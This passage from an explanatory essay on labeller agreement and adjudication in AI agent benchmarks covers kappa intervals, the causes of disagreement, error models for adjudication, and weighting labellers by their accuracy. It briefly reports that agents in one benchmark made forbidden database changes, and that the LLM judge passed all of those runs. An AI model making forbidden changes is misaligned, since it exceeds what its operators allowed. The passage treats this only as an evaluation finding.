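For the 23 pairs, the standard error of kappa is 0.086 / 0.636, or about 0.135. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of kappa, from roughly 0.39 to 0.92. Changing one answer would move kappa by about 0.07.

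Even this interval is only a guide. The formula treats chance agreement as known, and Vanbelle and colleagues warn that such intervals are unreliable for two observers and fewer than 30 items. The formula also fails when agreement is perfect, because it then gives an interval of zero width. Han and colleagues' annotators agreed on all 17 pairs in another check, mostly of runs that differed in their messages to the customer. But annotators who disagreed on 16% of such pairs in the long run would still have about a one in twenty chance of agreeing on 17 in a row.

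Han and colleagues found that their two annotators agreed with each other on 18 of the 23 pairs, while their automatic efficiency score agreed with one annotator on 12 and the other on 14. They conclude that counting tool calls misses something people can see, such as whether an extra call was a sensible check. That is plausible, and their examples support it, but a difference between 14 and 18 pairs is weak evidence. They would have needed about 160 pairs to get an interval of plus or minus 0.1 around their kappa. Their separate audit of the LLM judges used 75 runs and gave a kappa of 0.813, with a 90% interval from 0.70 to 0.92.

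The same formula gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.52 for the kappa of Im's policy labels after the meeting. The drop in kappa from 0.317 to 0.306 is therefore too small to show that agreement declined, and there is no evidence that the meeting improved it.

### Should 0.66 count as good?

Many papers interpret kappa with the verbal scale that Landis and Koch (1977) proposed in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. A negative kappa is "poor", values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". The scale gives readers who seldom meet kappa a starting point, but Landis and Koch called its divisions arbitrary, as *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study of child-care centres, notes. *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review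 of statistical methods, uses a stricter scale on which 0.40 to 0.59 is weak and 0.60 to 0.79 is moderate. Han and colleagues call their 0.658 moderate, though it is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale.

Vanbelle and colleagues advise against such scales, partly because the agreement people need depends on what they will do with the labels. A level that is acceptable for measuring the heart rates of recreational runners may be too low for a medical decision. Researchers also apply the scale to measures for which Landis and Koch did not design it. Im's final policy labels, for example, would be "fair" by kappa and "moderate" by AC1, although both are calculated from the same 240 answers. The words also leave out sampling error. The interval for Han and colleagues' 23 pairs runs from "fair" to "almost perfect".

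Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting several measures with confidence intervals, and how often each labeller used each label. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest way to do this is to print the four counts (both said yes, both said no, only the first said yes, only the second said yes). Readers can then calculate any of these measures and see whether one labeller was consistently stricter.

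### Agreement before adjudication, and accuracy

Kappa assumes independent labels, so researchers compute it before adjudication. After the second round of policy labels, Im's labellers still disagreed on 80 of the 360 answers, spread across 62 of the 120 runs. They settled these disagreements in a meeting without a third person, using the evidence in the runs, and wrote down a justification for each decision.

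Adjudication can also change the labelling rules. During the meeting, the labellers added a rule that if a customer confirms a change and then ends the conversation before the agent makes it, the agent should still make the change. This rule applied to seven runs. The published agreement figures come from labelling done without it, and nobody has measured how consistently two people would apply the final guidelines.

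The second round of policy labels falls between independent labelling and adjudication, because the labellers worked separately but had already judged the same runs and discussed the criterion with each other. New runs would have better tested whether the revised criterion was clear. Im does report both rounds, has released the original labels, and did not keep repeating the labelling until agreement reached a target.

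Even a properly computed kappa measures consistency, not correctness. Viera and Garrett (2005) use the comparison of shots at a target, which can land close together without hitting the bull's-eye. If a yes-or-no question has one right answer, exactly one of the two labels on each disputed run is wrong. Im's 31 policy disputes therefore mean that at least 31 of the 240 labels, or 13%, were wrong before adjudication. The true number could be higher, because both labellers may have made the same mistake on any of the other 89 runs.

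Im's LLM judge nearly always gave the same verdict when it judged a run again, but that verdict could be wrong. It passed all 11 runs in which human labellers found that the agent had made a forbidden change to the database.

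## What does disagreement say about a task?

Two labellers may disagree because one made a mistake, because the item is difficult or unclear, or because the guidelines don't cover it. Each cause needs a different fix, so a count of disagreements is of little use until someone finds out why they happened.

### Four causes of disagreement

A slip is a mistake that the labeller would admit on a second look, such as missing the one tool call in a long run that cancelled a booking. Only the label needs correcting.

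A hard item also has one right answer, but finding it takes specialist knowledge or many steps of reasoning. A careful person may get it wrong, and get it wrong again a week later. Benchmarks need hard items to separate strong models from weaker ones, but they also need labellers who can solve those items.

An ambiguous item has more than one defensible answer. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card". The benchmark's designers can reword such an item, accept several answers for it, or drop it.

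A criterion is open when the task is clear and the labellers agree on what the agent did, but the guidelines don't say how to label it. Policy compliance, on which Im's labellers agreed least, was at first an open criterion because the guidelines had no rule for mistakes that the agent corrected. The fix is to add a rule and then relabel.

### How to tell the causes apart

A team can investigate a disagreement in three ways. A new person can re-derive the answer, which means working it out from the evidence without seeing the labels or the key. The labellers can write down their reasons. Or the team can clarify the rule and have people label the items again.

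| Cause | Re-deriving the answer | Written reasons | Relabelling under a clearer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The right answer comes out easily | One labeller overlooked or misread something | Little change |
| Hard item | Experts reach the same answer, others often don't | One chain of reasoning has a gap | Little change |
| Ambiguous item | Careful people reach different answers | Both sets of reasons hold, on different readings of the task | Little change until someone rewords the task |
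| Open criterion | People agree on the facts but not on the label | Both labellers cite the same facts and apply different standards | Agreement rises, sometimes on a label that differs from the key |

Written reasons take the least work of the three, but people may write them to defend a guess. Re-derivation avoids that problem but takes about as much work as the original labelling, so researchers usually reserve it for disputed items.

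*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) contains an unusually clear example of an open criterion. Its benchmark has 1,000 pairs of Chinese government directives, and the first question about each pair is whether both directives concern the same policy. The original instruction was to call a pair unrelated only if the subjects clearly differed. A later codebook requires both directives to concern the same programme, regime or initiative, so similar measures in two different regions now count as unrelated.

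Two experts labelled 119 of the pairs under the new rule, without seeing each other's labels. They agreed on 88.2% of the pairs, but each agreed with the existing key on only about 43% to 45%. The existing key was based on a different rule, so the mismatches don't show that more than half of its labels were careless mistakes. Chang and colleagues have since relabelled some further pairs under the stricter rule, but they don't treat those labels, each from a single person, as a replacement key.

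The new rule did not remove every disagreement. The experts also had to say whether the later directive continued, broadened or narrowed the earlier policy. Both experts gave one of these three labels to 20 pairs, but they chose the same label for only 7 of them. They were more consistent about reversals, which usually name the document they repeal. Even with a definition of "narrower", people still have to judge cases such as a directive that covers fewer firms but imposes stricter duties on them.

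Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, tried to settle the rules before the main labelling began. For each of seven datasets, ten professional annotators labelled about 50 trial items and asked about unclear rules, and the researchers answered them and revised the guidelines. Five annotators then independently labelled each of 1,500 items per dataset. Kappa still ranged from 0.39, for a yes-or-no judgement about medical privacy, to 0.84, for sorting billing scenarios into 31 classes.

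Ke and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement reflects real difficulty in the tasks rather than inconsistent readings of the rules. The trial makes this more plausible, but annotators are unlikely to encounter every question about the rules in 50 items that they will in 1,500. Written reasons for a sample of the remaining disagreements would have tested the conclusion more directly.

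Another test is to have new people label the same items. If disagreement came mostly from careless individuals, a different pair should disagree about different things. For *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), two graduate students relabelled samples from four existing datasets, using the same instructions as the language models. Three of the datasets had a published kappa, of 0.80, 0.67 and 0.57. The students' agreement on these, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.87, 0.71 and 0.60 respectively. Three datasets are few, but the result suggests that a good part of the disagreement comes from the task and its instructions.

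### Labeller errors in one benchmark, key errors in another

Two benchmarks from 2026 had people solve questions without seeing the answer key and then investigated the mismatches. In one, every mismatch came from a labeller's error or an ambiguous question. In the other, the review led to corrections in seven of 100 keys.

*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tests whether agents can reason over long case files about crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. A typical question asks which conclusions no longer hold when a laboratory sample turns out to be contaminated, and which still hold because other evidence supports them. A program builds each case as a network of events, evidence and conclusions, and computes the answers from that network. A language model then writes the case up as roughly 800 log entries, but does not help produce the answers.

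For the human check, Moharir and colleagues took 200 of the 1,604 questions and gave each to three of 23 engineering students. The students worked independently and without the key, using the log entries that support the answer, 4.3 on average, and the links between them. Fleiss' kappa was 0.69. The majority matched the key on 173 questions, contradicted it on 8 and was unsure on 19.

Two other students from the pool then re-derived the answers to all 27 remaining questions before seeing the key, and a third settled any differences between them.

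| Result of the review | Majority contradicted the key | Majority was unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Key correct, labellers wrong | 6 | 14 |
| Question ambiguous | 2 | 5 |
| Key wrong | 0 | 0 |

The category "labellers wrong" includes both slips and hard items, but most of these 20 cases look like hard items. If each student slipped at random on 5% of questions, two of the three would slip on the same question only once or twice in 200. In 14 of the 20 cases the students were also unsure, whereas people who overlook something are usually confident. In one financial case, students relied on an early record of a bank transfer and did not account for a later fraud alert that invalidated it.

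A second exercise supports the same conclusion. Three people attempted each of 60 questions, this time with larger packets that mixed the supporting entries with misleading ones. The majority answer was correct on 38. Reviewers applied the same procedure to the other 22 and found 19 labeller errors, three ambiguous questions and no wrong keys. Accuracy was 80% on simple questions about times, which took three to five minutes, and 40% on questions about what would have happened otherwise, which took 15 minutes. If inattention were the only cause, the errors would probably have been spread more evenly across question types.

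*AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 questions, each with 26 answer options, about videos up to 27 minutes long. Many require the viewer to count events or connect scenes that are far apart. One author wrote each question and its key, and two others reviewed it by answering without seeing the key. Fleiss' kappa was 0.826, with the original key counted as one of the three answers. The reviewers flagged 22 questions, mostly because one of them had chosen a different option or found the wording ambiguous.

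The team corrected seven keys, replaced one question and clarified the wording of 23 others. These 31 changes outnumber the 22 flagged questions, so some of the problems were found another way. An and colleagues also checked early model answers for cases that the human review had missed, but they don't say which check led to which correction. So at most seven of the 22 flagged questions, about a third, had a wrong key.

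Kappa was higher in the benchmark with the wrong keys. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and neither could have shown whether mismatches came from labellers' errors or wrong keys. The likely source depends on how often each is wrong. If a reviewer answers 10% of questions incorrectly and 7% of the keys are wrong, 1,000 questions will produce about 93 mismatches from reviewer errors and 63 from wrong keys. If only 0.5% of the keys are wrong, about 100 mismatches will come from reviewer errors and four or five from wrong keys.

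The two benchmarks probably differ in this way because of where their keys came from. A program that traces links through a network won't miscount, although a bug could make it wrong on many questions at once, whereas a person watching a long video can easily miss an event. The labellers also differed. The reviewers for An and colleagues had helped create the benchmark and knew what its questions demanded, while Moharir and colleagues relied on unpaid students, most of whom probably had no training in medicine or fraud investigation.

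The students also saw only the evidence that supports the key, so they could check whether the answer follows from those entries but not whether another of the 800 entries contradicts them. The model that wrote the log might have added a misleading detail elsewhere, and the students who reviewed the disputed questions would not have seen it because they used the same packets. Moharir and colleagues check automatically that the prose preserves names, times and key facts, but they acknowledge that their structural checks validate the underlying network and not the prose. An and colleagues' reviewers had the whole video, so they could find an event that the question's author had missed. The first study's finding of "no wrong key" therefore applies only to the evidence in the packets.

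### Ambiguity that labelling uncovered

People sometimes discover that a task is ambiguous only when they have to choose a label. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) stops a recorded agent run at a risky moment and asks a model to continue it. In one scenario, the user wants the computer shut down at midnight, but a video-editing program is still open and may lose work. Three annotators independently labelled each of 251 sampled continuations. Depending on the sample, they judged how well the agent recognised the risk, which of six types of action it took, or whether the action was safe.

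Shang and colleagues dropped eight samples. In four, the scenario was unclear and contained no definite request from the user. These four had passed language-model review at every stage of construction and several rounds of human auditing. All four came from the samples that people were labelling by type of action, probably because annotators need to know what the request was to say whether an agent carried it out, asked about it or replaced it with something safer. The team removed these scenarios, and others with the same problem, from the benchmark.

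In the other four samples, the continuation fitted several labels. Three of these samples concerned the type of action and one concerned the recognition of risk. In a published example of overlapping action types, an agent warns the user to save any work but lets the automatic shutdown go ahead. The LLM judges classified this as carrying out the request, though a reader might give more weight to the warning. In such a case the task can stay as it is, but the guidelines need a rule for actions that do two things at once.

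A three-way split between annotators did not by itself lead to removal. On 11 of the 243 samples that remained, all three annotators chose different labels, and reviewers still settled on a final label. Shang and colleagues report agreement only for these 243 samples, which makes it look slightly higher. Average agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.771, but it would have been 0.746 if the annotators had disagreed completely on all eight dropped samples.

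Asking people whether an item is ambiguous may reveal different problems than their disagreement does. The students in Moharir and colleagues' study also rated the clarity of each question, and at least two of the three called 8 of the 200 ambiguous. None of these was among the seven that reviewers later found ambiguous. People may miss an ambiguity because they settle on one reading of a question, and they may blame the wording when a question is clear but hard.

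### Does disagreement measure difficulty?

Rein and colleagues (2024) tried to separate hard questions from flawed ones in GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that in GPQA's validation, experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field answered 65% of questions correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, despite spending over half an hour per question on average with full access to the web.

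Another figure for the experts, 74%, shows how easily flawed questions get confused with labellers' mistakes. *Sanity Checks* describes it as the experts' accuracy after setting aside questions they later considered flawed. Rein and colleagues' own abstract describes it as the experts' accuracy after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

For GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that most model developers report, both experts had to answer correctly while most of the non-experts failed. Two people guessing among four options would both pick the key only once in 16 attempts, so the experts' success is good evidence that the question has one answer and that the key is right. The non-experts' failure shows that the question is hard. The filter removes flawed questions, but it also removes sound ones that either expert got wrong, so the subset is probably missing some of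 the hardest good questions.

GPQA measured difficulty by non-experts' failures. Disagreement between qualified labellers is a different measure, and the evidence is mixed on whether it predicts models' failures. In Chang and colleagues' benchmark, the best models scored about 2.4 times as high on pairs where the two experts agreed as on pairs where they disagreed. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which concerns when agents should ask before acting, models also scored lower where three annotators had split two to one.

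Part of this gap is an artefact of scoring. If 60% of people would choose one label for an item and 40% the other, a model that answers like a randomly chosen person will match the more popular label only 60% of the time. Disputed items are also more likely to have a wrong key. A lower score on them may therefore mean that the items are hard for the models, that they have no single answer, or that the key is unreliable.

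*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from research in which language models marked children's short written answers to the same ten questions. How closely human markers agreed on a question did not predict how closely models agreed with them, and some of the questions that people marked most consistently were among the hardest for models. This is surprising, because unreliable human marks should limit how well any model can match them. But with only ten questions, the estimate is imprecise. The effect was 0.00 on a scale similar to that of a correlation, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28, so the study could have missed a modest relationship.

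Hardy suggests that people and models struggle for different reasons. Human markers disagree when an answer is ambiguous or the marking scheme is vague. Models have trouble with children's invented spellings, which a person can often read easily, and their marks can change with the wording of the instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined whether six features of a text were associated with disagreement. People disagreed more on longer texts, but none of the six features significantly predicted disagreement among models.

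Moharir and colleagues' results avoid the problem of unreliable human labels because a program computed the answer keys. The table compares the human majority, the best model given the case as structured data, and the best system given it as prose.

| Type of question | People | Model with structured data | System with prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact by time | 80% | 24% | 35% |
| Combining records from one period | 80% | 33% | 20% |
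| Resolving conflicting accounts | 70% | 89% | 28% |
| Reconstructing a chain of evidence | 60% | 77% | 18% |
| Tracing what an invalid finding affects | 50% | 82% | 18% |
| Asking what would have happened otherwise | 40% | 41% | 24% |

People found it hard to trace the effects of an invalid finding, but a model with the structured data answered 82% of those questions correctly. The same type of model did badly on questions about facts and times, which people found easiest, partly because the structured format leaves out details that appear in the prose. The comparison is also rough because people answered only ten questions of each type, from short packets, and the models are from the generation of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, well behind today's best. Even so, changing the format raised accuracy on one type of question from 18% to 82%, so a question's difficulty for a model depends partly on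 the format.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that mathematics problems people had rated as harder were generally harder for models too, with exceptions in geometry and algebra. *RIDE* (2025) reports a moderate correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and models' average accuracy on mathematics problems. But these ratings reflect how demanding a problem is, and people can agree perfectly on the answer to a demanding problem.

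*Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026) points out that people and models may find the same features of a text difficult to label but make mistakes on different examples. A benchmark's designers might therefore correctly predict that models will struggle with policy exceptions, but not which exceptions. Hardy advises using human agreement to check label quality, not to predict model performance.

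### One verdict or a distribution of labels?

Adjudication is based on the assumption that each item should have one label. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that this assumption often fails, especially for language. Suppose someone asks "Everything ok?" and the reply is "I'm just mad at my agent". One person may take that as a yes and another as a no without either being careless. Plank calls these differences human label variation and distinguishes them from errors such as lapses of attention.

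Plank divides existing methods into those that resolve variation in labels and those that embrace it. Majority voting and deleting items with low agreement both resolve it, but voting hides reasonable minority views and deletion wastes data. Plank wants researchers to publish every annotator's label and to compare models with the whole distribution of labels. One way to do this is cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to labels that people chose. If 60% of people answer "yes", a majority key would treat a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 as equally correct, but the first has a cross-entropy of 0.67 and the second has 1.85, which is worse.

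A pass-or-fail benchmark needs a verdict even when labellers disagree. An agent either cancels the booking or leaves it alone, and the distribution of labellers' opinions doesn't determine which action should pass. Rewarding an agent for matching that distribution over repeated runs wouldn't be sensible either. If 60% of labellers think a customer deserves compensation, an airline doesn't want its agent to pay six out of ten identical customers.

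This reply is right about runs, but it doesn't show that every task needs a single accepted answer. A key can accept either of two defensible outcomes. It can also require the agent to ask the customer which credit card to use, if the benchmark's designers think a good agent would ask.

As a compromise, Ke and colleagues count a model's label as correct if at least two of the five annotators chose it. This protects minority views and gives each item a clear result, but it can make items useless for comparing models. If there are two possible labels and the annotators split three to two, both labels pass and every model gets the point. If they split four to one, the lone annotator's label fails even if that annotator was the only careful one. *DelegationBench* instead scores models against the majority label and separately compares them with the full distribution of votes.

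Benchmark designers who keep the distribution of labels still need to find out why annotators disagreed. A four-to-one vote could mean that one annotator made a mistake, that one expert noticed what the other four missed, or that a fifth of reasonable people read the task differently. Plank acknowledges that researchers have largely neglected how to separate errors from meaningful variation. For an agent benchmark, a distribution is most informative for ambiguous items and open criteria. If the disagreement came from a mistake or a hard item, the minority label is wrong, and scoring models on how well they reproduce it would reward them for copying people's mistakes.

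## How much does a third reviewer improve the labels?

Suppose two labellers each get one yes-or-no question in ten wrong, and a third, equally accurate person settles their disagreements. If all three make mistakes independently, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. The real gain is usually smaller, because some items mislead everybody and the adjudicator never sees items that both labellers got wrong.

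### If everyone errs independently

Let e be the probability that a labeller is wrong about an item, and a the probability that the adjudicator is wrong about a disputed one. Both labellers are wrong with probability e². With only two possible answers they then agree, and nobody reviews the item. Exactly one of them is wrong with probability 2e(1 − e), and the adjudicator sides with that person with probability a. So

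final error = e² + 2e(1 − e)a

If each labeller's error rate (e) and the adjudicator's error rate on disputed items (a) are both 0.1, then out of 1,000 items the labellers agree on the right answer for 810, agree on the wrong answer for 10, and disagree on 180. The adjudicator misjudges 18 of the disputed items, which brings the total to 28 errors, or 2.8%. A majority vote of three equally accurate people has the same error rate but requires 3,000 labels, while adjudication requires 2,180. If the adjudicator errs on 5% of disputed items instead, the final error rate is 1.9%.

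The second labeller alone doesn't reduce the error at all, as long as every item has to keep a label. If a coin settled the 180 disputes, 90 of them would go wrong, and with the 10 agreed errors that makes 100, exactly as many as one labeller working alone. The second labeller shows where the mistakes probably are, and the adjudicator has to correct them. (A team could also drop the disputed items, which would leave 10 errors in 820, but many of the hard items would go too.)

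Assuming that the adjudicator has the same error rate as the labellers is probably too generous, because disputed items are harder than average. A person who errs on 10% of all items might err on 30% of the disputed ones, and the final error would then be 6.4%. But an adjudicator judges fewer items and can spend longer on each.

### Errors that everyone makes

Annotators' mistakes are not independent when something in the item causes them. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a project in which people marked names in texts. Annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-recognise names, so they agreed on wrong labels more often than chance would predict. A badly worded clause in an airline's policy could likewise lead people labelling agent runs to make the same mistake.

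Suppose that a share s of the items misleads everyone, the adjudicator included. The final error becomes

s + (1 − s) × [e² + 2e(1 − e)a]

and no adjudicator, however good, can bring it below s. The table keeps e at 10%.

| Adjudicator's error on disputed items | Final error if s = 0 | Final error if s = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
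| 50% (a coin) | 10.0% | 12.7% |

If 3% of items mislead everyone, even a perfect adjudicator leaves more errors than a mediocre one would without those items. Agreement statistics don't reveal the problem, because everyone agrees on the misleading items and the labellers' agreement rate rises slightly, from 82% to 82.5%.

The same problem arises in evaluating medical tests, and the US Food and Drug Administration gives an example in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). A new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 patients, and a definitive test settles the other nine without error. Seven labels are still wrong, all among the 211 patients on whom the first two tests agreed. If the errors of those two had been unrelated, the tests would have been wrong together on only one or two patients.

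The corrected labels also make the new test look more accurate than it is. It appears to detect 45 of 46 patients with the condition (98%) when measured against them, but it actually detects 44 of 51 (86%). The FDA therefore advises against using labels corrected in this way to estimate a test's accuracy. It points out that even settling the disputes by coin flip would make the new test seem to agree better with the standard.

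Benchmark teams run the same risk when they compare a model's answers with the key and review only the mismatches. They will miss every item on which the key and the model give the same wrong answer, and their corrections can only raise that model's score. A study of a national eye-screening programme, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, had a similar weakness. If the algorithm and the local grader agreed on an image that nobody had adjudicated, their shared grade became the reference grade, so neither could be marked wrong on that image.

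### Checking the items on which labellers agreed

The remedy is to have someone judge a random sample of the agreed items as well as all the disputed ones. The error rate in that sample, multiplied by the share of items on which the labellers agreed, estimates the share of all items that are wrong but would not have gone to adjudication.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large check of this kind, on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. One person wrote each question and its answer, and a second answered it without seeing the first answer. The team dropped any question on which the two answers disagreed, instead of adjudicating it. A third person then answered a random 1,000 of the remaining questions.

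The automatic grader marked 56 of the third person's answers wrong, and the team examined all of them:

| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The third person gave an incomplete answer, such as a year without the month | 7 |
| The third person contradicted their own source | 6 |
| The question or its key was faulty | 28 |

Wei and colleagues therefore put the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 1.8% to 3.8%. The most common faults were ambiguous questions, reputable sources that contradicted each other, and questions with more than one correct answer. One ambiguous question asked about the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another question had two correct answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

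Few of these 28 faults can be coincidences, because a question about a date or a name has many possible wrong answers and two people making unrelated mistakes would seldom give the same one. So the 2.8% is close to a direct measurement of s for the questions that survived the filter. If anything, it is too low, because all three people could have repeated the same published mistake. The team required at least two different websites for each question, but Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326.

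*Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, studies teams of agents and their harness, the rules and software that control how the agents use tools and share information. For recorded runs that earned less than full marks, GPT-5.5 judged whether there was a fault in an individual agent's work, in the messages between agents, or in the team's decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled a sample of these runs without seeing GPT-5.5's labels, and people acted only as adjudicators.

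GPT-5.5 and Gemini differed on 105 (9.2%) of the 1,137 judgements they both made. Human adjudicators agreed with GPT-5.5 on 69, with Gemini on 26 and with neither on 6, and left 4 unresolved. Reviewers also checked ten randomly chosen runs on which the models had agreed about all three kinds of fault. They confirmed 28 of the 30 judgements and corrected two.

If the error rate of 2 in 30 (6.7%) held for all 1,032 agreed judgements, about 69 would be wrong, more than twice the 32 GPT-5.5 labels that the adjudicators overturned. This estimate is very rough. The 95% interval for the error rate is about 1% to 22%, and it should be wider because the 30 judgements come from only ten runs. Those runs may also have been easier than average, since the models had agreed on everything about them.

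Even so, GPT-5.5 and Gemini probably make many of the same mistakes, because the check of 30 judgements found two errors. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, then based on the disputes, they would have made the same mistake on about two judgements in the whole set (26 × 69 / 1,032), and a check of 30 would be unlikely to include both of those judgements.

If a check of a sample of n agreed items finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 items and 1% for 300. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, it makes sense to check them all. The checker should answer without seeing the agreed label, and preferably should not have trained with the original labellers, because all three may then share a misreading of the guidelines. Checking a sample only estimates the errors in the unchecked items. To remove those errors, the team has to look for a pattern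 in the mistakes it found and search the rest of the benchmark for similar ones.

### Adjudication compared with a majority vote

The formula counts an adjudicator as one more vote, but people who discuss an item can also point out things the others missed. The best direct comparisons come from medical imaging, where the number of graders varies widely. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test such devices. Of these, 17% had one grader, 26% had two, and 25% had three or more; the number was unspecified for the rest.

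In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied photographs of the retina, which diabetes can damage. Doctors grade this damage on a five-step scale from none to most severe. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable images, then discussed every image they had disagreed on, both online and in live sessions, until they reached a consensus.

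The consensus differed from the majority vote on 113 images (6.2%), and in 97 of those the consensus grade was more severe. Of the 210 images that the consensus graded as moderate disease or worse, the individual specialists had identified between 74.4% and 82.1%, and their majority vote had identified 88.1%. The other 25 were added to this group only after discussion, and the majority had seen no disease in 22 of them.

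These figures treat the consensus as the truth, although the same three people produced it. The consensus was probably still an improvement usually, because the most common mistakes are ones that one person can point out and the others can check. When a specialist compared the consensus with the majority vote of three other eye doctors, the most common reason for a difference was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel (36%), followed by confusion between disease and an artefact such as dust on the lens (20%).

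The study could not measure shared errors, though. The specialists discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so an image that all three wrongly called healthy kept that label. Part of the gain came from clearer rules, because the specialists found that the standard definitions were ambiguous between grades and agreed on more precise boundaries as they worked.

The choice of labels affected how much better one model looked than another. Krause and colleagues scored three versions of their algorithm by the probability that it rates a more diseased eye above a less diseased one. The final version beat the previous one by 0.008 (0.986 against 0.978) on majority labels and by 0.026 (0.986 against 0.960) on consensus labels. The three versions ranked in the same order on both sets of labels. The researchers had tuned the final version on images graded by the same consensus procedure,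 which may have helped it match the consensus labels.

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) ran a stricter test in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*. Two separate panels of three radiologists each read about 1,100 chest X-rays. The radiologists in each panel first worked alone, then discussed disagreements anonymously online for up to two rounds, and settled any that remained by majority vote. The researchers measured agreement between the two panels, so neither panel was judged against its own labels. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement.

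| Finding | Single readers | Majority votes | After discussion | "Present" if any reader saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Air around the lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

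Most of the improvement came from having three readers. On average, alpha rose from 0.37 for single readers to 0.52 for majority votes, and discussion added only 0.03. But discussion helped a lot with fractures and fluid in the lungs, and hardly at all with the other four findings.

Fractures are easy to miss, but once one radiologist had pointed to a broken rib, the others generally agreed. In the panel that the researchers followed in detail, every disputed fracture ended up labelled "present". A majority vote gets such cases wrong whenever two people overlook what the third has seen. Accepting any radiologist's report of a fracture worked as well as discussion and took no extra time. For nodules, that rule did worse than a majority vote because radiologists often disagreed about whether a faint spot was a nodule.

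### From medical images to agent runs

When the verdict on a long agent run depends on one tool call among hundreds, a fault can be easy to miss, like a hairline fracture on an X-ray. If only one of three labellers notices that the agent cancelled the wrong booking, a majority vote may discard the only correct label, but an adjudicator who sees the quoted tool call will probably get it right. For this kind of fault, the evidence from radiology favours adjudication over voting. It may also favour sending a run to review whenever one labeller documents a fault, even if the other two agree with each other.

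Deciding whether an agent "communicated clearly" or "took reasonable care" takes judgment, much like assessing a faint spot on a lung. Discussion may lead the reviewers to agree with each other without making a different group likely to reach the same verdict.

Krause and colleagues' numbers don't apply directly to agent benchmarks. They had three specialists discuss each case, while a typical benchmark has one adjudicator decide it. Their readers were experts with years of training on an established scale, and 82% of the images were healthy, so most errors were misses. A benchmark may use students and a new rubric, and its labellers may make most of their errors by being too strict.

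Unlike radiologists reviewing old X-rays, an adjudicator for an agent benchmark can often test the answer, for instance by running the disputed code or querying the database. Testing can catch a mistake that all three people would otherwise have made, provided the task clearly defines the correct result.

### Weighting labellers by their accuracy

Instead of asking another person, a team can combine the labels it has and give more weight to the more reliable labellers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate reliability without knowing the right answers, for medical histories taken by several doctors.

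Their method starts from provisional labels, for example the majority vote. It estimates from these how often each labeller gives each answer when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no". With those error rates it recalculates the probability of each possible truth for every item, and uses the new probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. The two steps alternate until the figures settle. For each item,

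probability of a truth ∝ how common that truth is × the probability that each labeller would give the label they gave if it were the truth, multiplied over all labellers

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example that can be put in terms of policy violations. Suppose 20% of runs contain a violation, and three labellers behave as follows.

| Labeller | Says "violation" when there is one | Says "violation" when there is none | Label for this run |
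|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Violation |
| B | 65% | 30% | Violation |
| C | 90% | 20% | No violation |

For a violation, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For no violation, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of a violation is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three labellers reported one. The probability is low partly because violations are rare. If half of all runs contained one, it would be 34%, and the majority label would still probably be wrong.

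A labeller who answers at random has no effect on the result, but one who is consistently too strict is still useful because the model corrects for the strictness. The method does better than majority voting when labellers have different error patterns, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for those cases.

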